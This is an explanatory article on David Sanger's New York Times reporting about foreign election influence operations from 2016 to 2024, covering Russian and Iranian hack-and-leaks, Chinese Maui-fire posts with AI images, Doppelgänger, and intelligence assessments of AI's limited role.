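# David E. Sanger's reporting on AI-enabled disinformation and election interference

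## Sanger's reporting on the 2016 and 2020 elections

David E. Sanger is an American journalist who covers national security for The New York Times. He joined the paper in 1982 and became its chief Washington correspondent in 2006. Much of his later work is about cyberattacks between states. In 2012 he reported that President Obama had secretly ordered the Stuxnet attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities, and his book *The Perfect Weapon* (2018) covers cyberwar more broadly. He shared in the Times staff's 2017 Pulitzer Prize for coverage of Russia's covert operations abroad. Since 2016 he has also reported on foreign attempts to sway American elections, nearly always with co-authors.

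An influence operation is a covert effort by a foreign state to shape what people in another country believe or how they vote. US officials reserve the term "election interference" for attempts to disrupt the voting, the counting or the declaration of a winner. News reports often use it for both, and some of the political quarrel over 2016 comes from that confusion. Disinformation is false or misleading material spread deliberately, but an influence operation can also use true material. In a hack-and-leak, the operators steal private documents, often genuine ones, and release them to damage their owner. The theft may begin with spear phishing, a deceptive message written for one target to gain access to an account or network. Attribution covers both the judgement of who is behind an operation and the level of confidence in that judgement. Generative AI, software that produces text, images,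 audio or video on request, played no part in the Russian operation of 2016, in which people wrote the posts and the phishing emails.

### How the 2016 operation worked

*The Perfect Weapon* (Lipton, Sanger and Shane, 2016), a Times investigation published five weeks after the election, gave the fullest early account. Sanger later reused the title for his book. A Russian group nicknamed Cozy Bear entered the network of the Democratic National Committee (DNC) in the summer of 2015. An FBI agent called the DNC that September to warn it and reached the help desk. The contractor who answered was not sure the caller was a real agent and did not call back for weeks. The DNC installed serious monitoring tools only in April 2016.

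By then a second group, Fancy Bear, had also broken in. Investigators believe the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, directs it. Its operators apparently did not know about Cozy Bear and took many of the same documents. They also sent American political targets hundreds of emails that imitated a Google security alert and urged the reader to change a password. John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, received one on March 19. An aide, Charles Delavan, told a colleague that the email was legitimate; he says he meant to type "illegitimate". The mistake gave the hackers about 60,000 emails.

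Cozy Bear seems to have stolen documents for ordinary intelligence purposes. Publication turned espionage into an influence operation. In June a self-described lone hacker, Guccifer 2.0, began posting DNC files, and more stolen material appeared on a site called DCLeaks.com. WikiLeaks released 44,053 DNC emails on July 22, three days before the Democratic convention, and then the Podesta emails in daily batches from October 7. Guccifer 2.0 claimed to be Romanian, but when the journalist Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai questioned him in Romanian, native speakers concluded that the answers had come from Google Translate. This apparent use of machine translation, which helped expose the operators, is about as close as the story comes to AI.

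The Russian campaign also included social media accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, an organisation of paid commentators in St. Petersburg, posing as Americans. The December 2016 article, which is about the hacking, does not mention the agency. Russians also probed election systems. On October 7 the US government announced that most of the "scanning and probing" came from servers of a Russian company. According to a Times report archived by News Sniffer, it did not blame the Russian state for those probes. The intelligence agencies did so three months later, in a report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates them. According to that report, *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections* (2017), Russian intelligence had gained access to parts of several state or local electoral boards, though not to the kinds of system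 that count votes. Of Russia's actions in 2016, this was the closest to interference in the strict sense.

### Who did it, and why

Sanger's reporting in the summer of 2016 was more certain about who was behind the breach than about the motive. In a July passage that Election Law Blog quoted under his name, he wrote that researchers had traced the breach to two Russian intelligence agencies, but that whether Putin had ordered the thefts was "anyone's guess". Days later, Sanger and Eric Schmitt reported that American intelligence officials had "high confidence" that the Russian government was behind the theft, but said they did not know whether it was routine spying or an attempt to manipulate the election.

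*Yet More Thoughts on the DNC Hack* (Goldsmith, 2016) discussed that article on the day it came out. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had served in George W. Bush's Justice Department, objected to treating the matter as settled for two reasons. First, anonymous officials' confidence was no substitute for a public case, which the government could hardly make without exposing its sources. Second, the conduct was not obviously new, since states routinely spy on foreign parties and the United States has itself covertly supported favoured parties abroad. Goldsmith still thought the DNC hack seemed different, because of the volume of material and because a foreign adversary was working against an American presidential candidate. Susan Hennessey, a former National Security Agency (NSA) lawyer, told PolitiFact for *What we know about Russia's role* that the evidence pointed towards an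 intention to help Donald Trump, but that this remained speculative.

In December, officials were still divided over Russia's motives. The CIA had concluded that Russia wanted Trump to win. *Russians hacked GOP but hid it, U.S. intelligence agencies say* (Anchorage Daily News, 2016) also reported the view that Russia mainly wanted to disrupt the campaign and undercut confidence in the vote. Intelligence officials said the Russians were as surprised as anyone by the result.

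Parts of the December investigation are overstated. Lipton and colleagues wrote that there was no way to be certain of the hack's ultimate impact, but in the same passage credited it with "devastating effectiveness". Near the end they listed three possible Russian goals, the last of which was to elect Trump, and said the scheme had achieved all three. They had evidence that the leaks forced resignations and took up the Clinton campaign's time, but not that the leaks decided the election. They also called the Russian operation the first such attempt by a foreign power in American history, which is true only of its digital form. ODNI recorded that the Soviet Union had used forgeries and planted press stories against American candidates during the Cold War.

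### The January 2017 assessment

The CIA, the FBI and the NSA wrote the assessment, and ODNI published a declassified version on January 6, 2017. The agencies judged with high confidence that Putin had ordered an influence campaign to undermine public faith in the democratic process, denigrate Clinton, and harm her electability and potential presidency. They were equally confident that Putin and his government had developed a clear preference for Trump, and that the GRU had used Guccifer 2.0 and DCLeaks to release stolen data and had passed material to WikiLeaks.

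The agencies differed on one point. The CIA and FBI had high confidence that Putin "aspired to help" Trump's chances when possible by discrediting Clinton, while the NSA had moderate confidence. In the agencies' usage, a confidence level describes the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, while words such as "likely" express probability. So the NSA agreed with the conclusion but thought the support for it was weaker.

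The agencies did not assess whether the campaign had changed the result, saying that they do not analyse American politics or public opinion. Trump insisted that it had no effect, but the report supported neither his claim nor the belief that Russia had won him the presidency.

Sanger was among the Times reporters who covered the release of the declassified intelligence report. An early version of The New York Times' *Putin Ordered 'Influence Campaign' Aimed at U.S. Election, Report Says* (2017) warned that sceptics would attack the report because it contained nothing on how the agencies had reached their conclusions. The article also wrongly attributed to the agencies the view that the GRU turned to WikiLeaks after its earlier disclosures drew too little attention. The report instead says that Moscow most likely chose WikiLeaks for its self-proclaimed reputation for authenticity.

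### The stolen emails as news

The leaks needed newspapers and television to reach most voters, and critics have since accused the press of doing Russia's work for it. Lipton and colleagues largely conceded the point, writing that every major publication, including the Times, had run multiple stories from the emails, "becoming a de facto instrument of Russian intelligence". Neera Tanden, a Clinton ally whose private remark that Clinton's instincts were "suboptimal" ended up on television, told them she could not believe that reporters were covering it. She also argued that a publisher who cared about transparency would have released everything at once, whereas WikiLeaks put out between 1,800 and 3,000 emails a day.

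Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, answered that the site chose material for its newsworthiness and that publishing such material during an election is part of a free election. Assange was defending his own conduct, but his argument does not depend on his motives. ODNI found no evident forgeries in what WikiLeaks released. The emails revealed what Clinton had told large banks in speeches she had refused to make public, and they showed DNC officials favouring her over Bernie Sanders in a contest the committee was running. A newspaper that did not publish this material would have been withholding true and relevant facts about a candidate.

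This defence works much better for the bank speeches than for Tanden's remark. It also doesn't answer the complaint that coverage dwelt on gossip and said too little about where the documents came from. An editor can publish the substance and still report the theft prominently, and the criticism that many failed to do both in 2016 is harder to answer. The Times faced the choice again in 2024, when its reporters received documents stolen from the Trump campaign.

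### Did the fake accounts change votes?

The best evidence on the social media side came years later, in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The study used a panel of 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them several times between April 2016 and the election, then asked them afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected some 1.2 billion posts made over eight months by the accounts these users followed, and picked out those from accounts that Twitter later identified as foreign influence operations. They then compared each person's exposure to these posts with the change in that person's views and voting preference.

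By a rough calculation, 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post. But 1 percent of respondents accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed held about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Their central estimate for the vote was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90 percent interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. A 0.78-point shift towards Trump is about the size of his margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, though winning Wisconsin alone would not have given Clinton the presidency.

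The researchers could not tell which posts people read, and nobody assigned exposure at random, so they do not call the relationship causal. They studied one platform, and they state that their results do not cover hacking or phishing. That exclusion is the most important limit for the Times's 2016 reporting. Voters learned of the stolen emails largely through the domestic press. Some of those 106 daily news posts presumably carried stories about the emails, and the study counts them as ordinary American news. Its null result therefore weakens the case that the trolls swung votes, but it does not measure the effect of the hack-and-leak. The researchers add that Russia's social media campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked.

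### The 2025 dispute

The assessment became a political issue again in Trump's second term. In May 2025 John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, ordered a review of how analysts had produced it, the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025). According to TRT World's *CIA challenges probe into Russia's support for Trump in 2016 election* (2025), the reviewers thought the judgement that Putin wanted to help Trump deserved the "moderate" confidence the NSA had given it, but they did not contest the judgement itself. The Japan Times reported that they faulted John Brennan, the CIA director in 2016, for demanding that the assessment include the Steele dossier, a set of unproven allegations about Trump and Russia. They also praised the analysts' "strong adherence to tradecraft standards".

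Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, went much further. In a July 18 press release, *New Evidence of Obama Administration Conspiracy to Subvert President Trump's 2016 Victory* (ODNI, 2025), she accused Obama and his national security cabinet of manufacturing intelligence to prepare "a years-long coup". Another ODNI release that month (2025) drew on a report by House Republicans, who objected that the president had ordered the assessment, agency heads had directed it and just five analysts had written it.

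The papers that ODNI (2025) declassified include a 2016 email reporting no indication of a Russian threat to manipulate the vote count by cyber means. The email and the assessment can both be true, because the email concerns interference with the count and the assessment concerns an effort to influence voters. The assessment also reported that the systems Russia had reached did not tally votes.

Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee called the treason accusation baseless in their *Response to DNI Gabbard's Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (HPSCI Minority, 2025). The Associated Press (2025) headlined its report *Gabbard's claims of an anti-Trump conspiracy are not supported by declassified documents*. Even The Washington Times (2025), which wrote of a "Russia hoax", found one of Gabbard's conclusions misleading. A CBS News correspondent asked Gabbard how the new papers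 changed earlier findings, given that a Senate committee that included Marco Rubio had already devoted a volume to the assessment. She did not answer directly. That volume, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Intelligence Community Assessment*, has sections on the confidence levels and the Steele material. The committee, under Republican control, had called the assessment sound in 2018.

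The complaints about confidence levels and the dossier both have merit. They are reasons to hold the judgement on Putin's motive a little less firmly, as the NSA did from the start, but they fall far short of showing that anyone invented it.

### The 2020 election

In January 2020 Sanger, Matthew Rosenberg and Nicole Perlroth reported in "'Chaos Is the Point'" that Russian hackers and trolls had become harder to trace. Officials told them that Fancy Bear had moved some of its work to servers inside the United States, where the law restricts what American spy agencies may do.

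The most visible foreign operation that autumn was Iranian. Democratic voters in Florida and other states received emails, supposedly from the far-right Proud Boys, that threatened them if they did not vote for Trump. On October 21, Sanger and Julian Barnes reported US officials' announcement that Iran had sent the emails and that both Iran and Russia had obtained voter registration data. A year later the Justice Department charged two Iranians, alleging that the conspirators had taken information on more than 100,000 voters from a state election website. They had also circulated a staged video that purported to show a hacker casting fraudulent ballots. Foreign operatives prepared deepfakes (AI-made video or audio of things people never said or did) that year but did not use them.

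## The first reports of AI-made disinformation, 2023 to spring 2024

In August 2023, wildfires on the Hawaiian island of Maui killed about 100 people. Within days, social media accounts claimed in some thirty languages that the US military had started the fires while testing a secret "weather weapon". Some posts included pictures of burning roads and houses that were apparently AI-generated. In *China Sows Disinformation About Hawaii Fires Using New Techniques*, Sanger and his Times colleague Steven Lee Myers (2023) blamed China for the posts and presented them as possible groundwork for the 2024 election. They relied on researchers at Microsoft, the security company Recorded Future, the RAND Corporation, the University of Maryland and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites.

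### Tracing the "weather weapon" story

Recorded Future published first, on August 30. According to its report, *Converging Narratives on Hawaii Wildfires Advance Different Influencers' Objectives* (2023), the posts claimed that a US military defector had told MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, about the weapon. As proof, some linked to a TikTok video that supposedly showed a laser destroying buildings in Chile but actually showed an electrical transformer exploding. The analysts found the same text in over 25 languages on dozens of platforms, and they recognised several accounts from earlier campaigns against the US government. They concluded that the network was "likely" the work of people in China aligned with its government.

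In NewsGuard's *Pro-China Disinformation Campaign Claims US Started Maui Fires*, Wang and Xu (2023) identified 85 accounts on 14 platforms that had spread the claim. The earliest post they found was in Chinese, published on 163.com on August 14, at least two days before the first versions in other languages. The translations read awkwardly, and one Korean article still had Chinese text at the bottom. Many copies contained the same stray string, "starter2023-08-14 18:53", which suggests that the accounts were copying one original. Meta told NewsGuard that some of the Facebook accounts belonged to a Chinese spam operation it had monitored since 2019. Wang and Xu were confident that Chinese speakers had launched the campaign, but could not determine whether the Chinese government was directly involved.

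Neither group mentioned AI-made images. The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center, which tracks state influence operations, reported them and counted posts in 31 languages, including Igbo and Guarani. Microsoft told the Times that the images "appear to be exclusively used" by the accounts in this campaign and that it had found them nowhere else online, so the operators probably made the images themselves or had someone make them. The evidence linking the accounts to China is separate and consists of language, timing and reused accounts.

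Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks*, from April 2024, attributed the campaign to Storm-1376, the company's label for a network linked to the Chinese Communist Party that other researchers call Spamouflage. Sanger and Myers had been less careful than their sources in September 2023. They wrote that Recorded Future had reported a covert campaign by "the Chinese government", but it had reported a likely one by actors aligned with that government.

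Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, denied the accusations on September 18 and said that if anyone was spreading disinformation, it was the Times. Fact-checkers at Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, rated her statement false in *China Boosts Anti-US Conspiracy Theory About Maui Fire*. They mostly repeated the findings behind the Times article, but they also found bloggers on the Chinese platform Baidu posting the story in identical words. An August 24 article on Sohu, another Chinese site, said MI6 had done "months of investigation" into the fire, which had started only 16 days earlier. The story was plainly invented, and Chinese sites carried it, but the fact-checkers did not establish who, if anyone, ordered it.

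### What the article claimed

Sanger and Myers called the campaign a "rapid change of tactics" by a country that had largely stayed out of the 2016 and 2020 elections and had mostly defended its own policies online. The change looks more gradual in other records. In the summer of 2020, the same network was already posting English-language videos that attacked the Trump administration, according to *Spamouflage Goes to America* by Nimmo, François and colleagues. Microsoft's *Sophistication, scope, and scale* (2023) reports that before the 2022 midterms, Chinese accounts posed as American voters of various political views and replied to real users. Sanger and Myers also report that Biden had complained to Xi Jinping in 2022 about false stories of American bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine.

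They also reported the researchers' suggestion that China was building up accounts for later use, perhaps in the 2024 election, in which US officials then thought Beijing would favour Trump. Clint Watts, the head of Microsoft's team, told them, "This would be Russia in 2015." Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024) partly supports this suggestion. It describes Chinese-run accounts that asked Americans contentious questions, possibly to learn what divides voters. Some of these accounts dated from 2012 or 2013 but took on their current personas only in early 2023, so their operators had probably bought or repurposed them.

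Those accounts, however, posted almost entirely about American domestic issues. The Maui accounts posted the same text in dozens of languages, a poor way to win American voters' trust. Watts's comparison also omits hacking, although stolen emails were the part of Russia's 2016 operation that dominated American news. Four days before the Times article, Microsoft wrote in *China, North Korea pursue new targets while honing cyber capabilities* (2023) that it had not seen China combine cyberattacks with influence operations, as Russia and Iran did.

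The broadest claim in the article came from RAND, whose researchers predicted that AI would enable a "critical jump forward" in influence operations. In the paper behind this phrase, *The Rise of Generative AI*, Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues (2023) wrote that the jump would be in "the plausibility of the messenger rather than the message", and they regarded better false messages as "an incremental improvement". Until then, operators had to either pay many people to write convincing posts or have automated accounts repeat the same material, which often led platforms to find and remove the accounts. A language model could run thousands of accounts that each wrote differently, used regional slang, posted about a dog or a birthday party, and only sometimes mentioned politics. Readers would see what looked like broad public agreement, a deception known as astroturfing.

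By that standard the Maui campaign was old-fashioned. Its operators used AI to embellish the message, but the accounts that posted it had generic names and all used the same words. Marcellino and colleagues had drafted their paper in February 2023 and lightly updated it in May, before the fires. They had no evidence then that Beijing was posting material made with generative AI, and they doubted that even convincing social media campaigns have much effect. That October, *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino, 2023) discussed a much larger Chinese network that Meta had exposed. More than half a million Facebook users followed at least one of its accounts, yet people still seemed to be running it, with marginal results. The Maui campaign was not the first sign that the forecast was coming true, though a reader of the Times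 article could easily think it was.

Sanger and Myers said early in their article that few users seemed to have engaged with the most outlandish claims. By NewsGuard's count, the posts with visible view counts had 40 views between them as of September 5, though many platforms do not show such counts. Wang and Xu found 564 likes, comments and reposts in all. One Korean post had 341 reposts, all from Arabic-language accounts, and more than 90 replies, most of them apparently from bots offering compliments such as "You really look gorgeous". If the total of 564 includes that post, most of the recorded engagement was probably fake.

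Americans spread a similar story much more successfully. On August 10, four days before the earliest Chinese post, the internet personality Stew Peters wrote that only a "directed energy weapon" could have destroyed the town of Lahaina. His post had over 430,000 views by the end of the month, according to Recorded Future. The company's analysts thought the Chinese network had very likely drawn on such existing theories, and they warned of a feedback loop in which American extremists cite foreign posts that echo their own claims.

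### Were the images among the first of their kind?

Sanger and Myers described the Maui posts as "among the first" to use AI tools to make disinformation look authentic. In the version The Japan Times republished, the posts are among the first "known" to have done so, which is safer wording, but even that claim is true only of a narrow category.

Spamouflage, which had used AI-generated faces as profile pictures in 2020, used AI-generated presenters in two videos from a fictitious broadcaster called Wolf News in late 2022. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, described in *Deepfake It Till You Make It* how its analysts identified the presenters. They first took the man and woman for paid actors, but a reverse image search found both in unrelated marketing videos. In one, the man introduced himself as "Mr. Cruise" and said he was an avatar. Both were stock characters, "Jason"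 and "Anna", from Synthesia, a British company whose AI video service cost from $30 a month. Graphika had not previously seen a state-aligned operation use video of AI-generated people. The scripts were full of grammatical errors, and no video had more than 300 views. In February 2023, the Times covered the anchors as a first in *The People Onscreen Are Fake. The Disinformation Is Real*, where Satariano and Mozur (2023) noted their stilted voices and badly synchronised lips.

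AI-made still images also predate Maui. Microsoft had seen suspected Chinese accounts posting them since about March 2023, and believed they came from diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns labelled pictures into random noise. Given a written description, it starts from random pixels and removes noise until the picture matches the words. In one image, the Statue of Liberty had too many fingers on the hand holding the torch. Still, real users reposted these images more often than they had reposted the network's earlier visuals, which is the best evidence from this period that AI helped a Chinese operation.

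Governments had experimented with deepfakes even earlier. In May 2024 CNN reported that Chinese and Iranian operatives had prepared fake audio and video for the closing weeks of the 2020 election but never released it. The NSA had collected the intelligence. CNN's sources did not know what the fakes showed or why the operatives held them back. Some officials who saw the intelligence at the time were unimpressed. "The technology has to be good; I don't think it was that good," one former official said, adding that China also lacked the appetite for risk. Because the fakes were never released, they do not contradict the claim about Maui, but they do show that the intention to use deepfakes dated back to at least 2020.

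The Maui campaign was still new in its use of AI pictures in a false story about a breaking disaster. Sanger and Myers thought the pictures were meant to make the story plausible. Microsoft later wrote that the network used them to make its posts "more eye-catching". That seems more accurate, since a picture of a burning road is not evidence of a weather weapon.

On the day Taiwan voted in January 2024, Spamouflage posted audio, probably AI-made, in which Terry Gou, the owner of the electronics company Foxconn, seemed to endorse a presidential candidate. Gou had made no such statement, and YouTube acted before many people heard it. This was the first time Microsoft had seen a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. Its analysts headed that part of their report "AI surges (but fails to sway)". Lee Foster, a specialist in foreign influence operations, told CNN that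 operators had rarely had trouble making content but struggled to get it in front of enough of the right people, and that AI had not yet helped with that.

### Copied news sites and borrowed opinions

Russia was working on that problem. During the Maui fires, its state media had mostly amplified things Americans were already saying, such as the complaint that money for Ukraine should go to Hawaii. Caroline Amy Orr Bueno, a University of Maryland researcher, told Sanger and Myers that the slogan "Hawaii, not Ukraine" had begun with one obscure account the day after the fires started. It then passed through right-wing American accounts to Russian state media and reached thousands of users.

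Seven months later, Sanger made this kind of amplification a main subject. In The New York Times' *Russia Amps Up Online Campaign Against Ukraine Before U.S. Elections* (2024), Julian Barnes and Sanger reported that Russia had stepped up its efforts to stop military funding for Ukraine, which Congress was then debating. According to the disinformation experts and intelligence assessments they cited, Russia had become better at hiding its role. They acknowledged that opposition to the aid might have arisen without Russian help.

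Much of the article concerns Doppelgänger, a loosely linked network that imitates real news sites in the United States, Germany, Israel, Japan and elsewhere. Its operators copy a site, put a distorted or invented story on the copy, and lead readers to it. SecurityWeek reported that anyone who went straight to the web address saw a blank page or an error, because readers were supposed to arrive through social media posts and advertisements. That presumably made the forgeries harder for outsiders to inspect. Telegram channels and groups of automated accounts on X spread the links, according to DomainTools' *The SDA / Structura / Doppelgänger, Influence Operations, Infrastructure, Reach, and Potential* (2026). OSW, a Polish research institute, cites US documents that name Sergei Kiriyenko, a deputy head of Putin's presidential administration, as the official leading the effort.

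The authorities can act against forged news sites, and the US government shut down a group of them in September 2024. Russian amplification of real American opinions is harder to counter. Barnes and Sanger gave the example of a member of Congress who argues that money for Ukraine should go to the southern border. The First Amendment protects that speech, and fact-checkers cannot refute it because it is an opinion. Russia only boosts it artificially. Officials who want to expose the boost must prove it, then explain it without seeming to accuse the politician of working for Moscow. The boost's effect is also very hard to measure, because nobody knows how far the remark would have spread anyway.

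The article refers to "harder-to-trace technologies", but it mainly describes concealment and imitation, neither of which requires generative AI. As part of the wider operation, the government said in September 2024, the network's operators also ran accounts that posed as CNN and the BBC and posted some AI-made images and video. Lisa Kaplan, whose company Alethea supplied some of the research for the Times article, told SC Media that the use of generative AI had "so far been limited".

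Barnes and Sanger considered these methods "far more skillful" than the American personas Russia invented in 2016. The methods may well be better hidden, but that does not make them more persuasive. The reporters had much more evidence of Russia's efforts than of any effect on voters or Congress. Borrowing real grievances was not new either. Recorded Future had called it consistent with Russia's historic doctrine of "active measures", the Soviet-era term for covert political influence.

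### *New Cold Wars*

Sanger's book *New Cold Wars*, published in April 2024, places these campaigns within a larger argument that American leaders wrongly believed for 30 years that trade would draw Russia and China into the Western order. In his account, the United States now faces two major adversaries with different aims. In an NPR interview, carried by Central Florida Public Media as *Technology and disinformation places U.S. in multiple cold wars, author argues*, Sanger said that the confrontation with Russia was military and "also a disinformation war", while the competition with China was mostly technological.

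Sanger attributed the difference between China and Russia to their ambitions. He told GZERO Media that China wants to be the leading power by 2049, and to lead "something worth being the top dog of". Russia, he said, has no such prospect, so its only source of power is disruption. But he thought both had "every incentive" to be "subtle actors" in the background of the presidential election, and that they would gain considerably by coordinating. He was describing their motives, however, and the researchers and officials he had interviewed about Maui saw no sign that the two countries were working together, although their messages often matched.

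In PBS's *David Sanger on "New Cold Wars" and the Return of Superpower Conflict* (2024), Walter Isaacson asked Sanger whether the Russian campaign had affected that week's debate in Congress over aid to Ukraine. "It's really hard to tell," Sanger answered, because the Russians were now amplifying Americans' own words. He added that China was beginning to copy what it learned from Russia. He mentioned AI only as something the powers were competing over, citing American limits on the advanced chips China could buy and a Microsoft investment in the Emirati company G42, which he saw as an attempt to keep China out of the Middle East.

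## The 2024 election: an Iranian hack and the intelligence view of AI

In April 2024, Sanger expected Russia and China to work quietly in the background of the presidential race. The foreign operation that made news that summer was an Iranian hack-and-leak much like Russia's in 2016. In *The hacking of US presidential campaigns begins*, Sanger and his Times colleague Michael Gold wrote that Iran had made "the first significant move" of the campaign.

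### How the hack worked

Their main source was Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024), published on August 9. The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Mint Sandstorm, work for the intelligence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. They broke into the email account of a former senior adviser to a presidential campaign. In June they used it to email a high-ranking campaign official, who had reason to trust the sender. The message looked like a forwarded email and contained a link. Clicking the link routed traffic through a web address the hackers controlled before opening the expected page.

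On August 10 Politico reported that it had received internal Trump campaign documents, and the campaign blamed hostile foreign sources. The Times had received what looked like the same documents. Sanger and Gold made clear that little of this was proven. Microsoft would not name the campaign without the victim's permission. Tom Burt, the head of its customer security team, said the company could not tell whether the phishing had worked. The documents might have come from an unrelated leak inside the campaign. Trump said the hackers had obtained only "publicly available information".

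The government answered most of these questions within seven weeks. On August 19, ODNI, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly attributed the hack of Trump's campaign to Iran (ODNI, 2024). On September 18, they added that the hackers had emailed excerpts of the stolen material to people associated with Biden's campaign in late June and early July (ODNI, 2024). No recipient was known to have replied.

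Nine days later prosecutors unsealed charges against three employees of the Revolutionary Guard. According to the Justice Department's *Three IRGC Cyber Actors Indicted for ‘Hack-and-Leak’ Operation*, the hackers began breaking into the personal accounts of people around the campaign in May. They stole files on possible running mates from one campaign official and sent them to several news organisations between July 22 and August 31. The charges are only allegations, but they connect the break-in to the documents, which Sanger and Gold could not do in August. Iran denied involvement.

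Neither the article nor Sanger's August 27 account on *The Daily*, the Times podcast, credited the break-in to AI. The hackers used ordinary phishing from a hijacked account. Sanger and Gold thought this more sophisticated than Iran's attempts in 2020, and suggested that the hackers had learned from Russia's success in 2016. There is little evidence for that, and Iran more plausibly copied Russia's leaking of stolen material than its method of breaking in. The email that caught John Podesta in 2016 imitated a Google alert, not a message from a colleague. The Justice Department also lists phishing from hijacked accounts among the techniques of a hacking campaign that the three Iranians allegedly began around January 2020.

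### The decision not to publish

The person offering the documents used an AOL account and the name "Robert". *Iranian hackers tried to sell stolen Trump info to Biden campaign* (Tucker and Klepper, 2024) reported that Politico began receiving emails from the account on July 22. The emails included a dossier on JD Vance dated February 23, almost five months before Trump chose him as his running mate. Politico, the Times and The Washington Post described the material in general terms and did not publish it.

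Sanger and Gold told readers roughly what the files contained: research on possible running mates, including Vance's past remarks criticising Trump, which they called typical of vetting documents. Trump called the material "boring information". Since a vetting file largely collects things a politician has already said, an editor could reasonably doubt it was worth publishing. When CNN (2024) asked the Times for its reasons, a spokesperson said the paper does not discuss editorial decisions about ongoing coverage. The Post said that it weighs a document's authenticity, the source's motives and the public interest.

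Judd Legum objected in Popular Information's *Major outlets change standards for hacked emails, protect Trump* that the same newspapers had covered the stolen Democratic emails heavily in 2016. The Times editorial board wrote in October 2016 that Hillary Clinton could have avoided the damage by releasing the information earlier. Legum acknowledged that editors might now regret their 2016 coverage, but noted that none of the three outlets had said so. In The Bulwark's *The Case for Publishing the Hacked Trump Documents*, Marc Caputo argued that journalists should publish what is true and newsworthy. By that test, it was hard to ignore a 271-page file on a vice-presidential candidate's strengths and "potential vulnerabilities", compiled while his own side was considering him.

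The Trump campaign had changed its position as well. In 2016 Trump had said, "We love WikiLeaks." In 2024 his campaign's spokesperson, Steven Cheung, said that outlets reprinting the documents would be "doing the bidding of America's enemies".

The two cases differ in ways that favour the Times. WikiLeaks had already put the Podesta emails online, so newspapers were deciding how to cover documents that anyone could read. In August 2024 the three outlets held files that nobody had released, and publishing them would have completed Iran's operation for it. The independent journalist Ken Klippenstein published the Vance file in late September. Clinton's private speeches to banks were also bigger news than a collection of Vance's old remarks. These differences don't answer Legum's complaint, which concerns the lack of an explanation. Readers could not tell whether the Times had adopted a new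 rule for stolen documents or had simply judged these not newsworthy.

"Robert" later approached Legum too. The material included a four-page letter dated September 15 from a lawyer for Trump to several people at the Times, according to CyberScoop's *Iranian-linked election interference operation shows signs of recent access* (2024). The date suggests that the hackers still had access to someone's email a month after the government named Iran.

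### What the intelligence agencies said about AI

On July 9, ODNI began a series of public updates on election threats. The Washington Times (2024) reported that an official called AI "a malign influence accelerant" because it helped foreign operators produce fake content faster and tailor it more convincingly.

Three weeks later, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late-July 2024* (2024) described each country's aims. Russia was still "the predominant threat". It was backing a presidential candidate, whom officials elsewhere identified as Trump, and trying to sway congressional races and undermine confidence in the vote. Iran was trying to influence the presidential race, probably to avoid a result that would raise tensions with the United States. China probably did not plan to influence that race, but might attack candidates for lower offices. ODNI did not mention AI in this update.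 It highlighted the marketing and public relations firms that foreign states were hiring, and the Americans who spread their messages, knowingly or unknowingly.

ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) reported that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate aspects of foreign influence operations" but had not revolutionised them. Russia had produced the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video. Iran had used AI to help write social media posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish. Pro-China accounts had used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures in posts on drugs, immigration and abortion, but ODNI had not seen China use AI in any operation aimed at the election's outcome.

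ODNI ranked Russia first by the amount of AI content it produced. It noted that Russia had released and spread this material to varying degrees, so some of it may have reached hardly anyone. The official who briefed reporters gave no figure for the volume, according to Landay and Brunnstrom of Reuters in *US intelligence agency says Russia is producing the most amount of AI*.

ODNI named three obstacles that foreign actors had to overcome before AI content became a greater danger. They had to get around the restrictions built into many AI tools without being detected, develop sophisticated models of their own, and deliver the content to the right audience. An official said they were "behind in each of these three areas", The Washington Times (2024) reported. Better tools would not help much with the last, because an operator with an unrestricted model can make any number of fakes and still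 have no readers. China's posts about the Maui fires had the same problem. ODNI expected operators to seek an audience by passing material through prominent people, posting it on imitation news sites or presenting it as a leak.

Shannon Bond's NPR report on this briefing, carried by Connecticut Public as *U.S. officials say Russia is embracing AI for its election influence efforts* (2024), quoted the official's summary that "information operations are the threat, and AI is an enabler". CNN's Sean Lyngaas described the assessment as a counterpoint to some of the "media and industry hype" about AI.

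### China's preference

Sanger and Myers reported in September 2023 that, according to intelligence officials, China's leaders preferred Trump. He had called for pulling Americans out of Japan and South Korea, while Biden had cut off China's access to the most advanced chips. By August 2024 officials were less definite, telling Sanger and Gold that Chinese hackers seemed "uncertain how to play the election", having reasons to dislike both Trump and Kamala Harris. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024) said that Russia preferred Trump, Iran preferred Harris, and China was not seeking to influence the presidential election.

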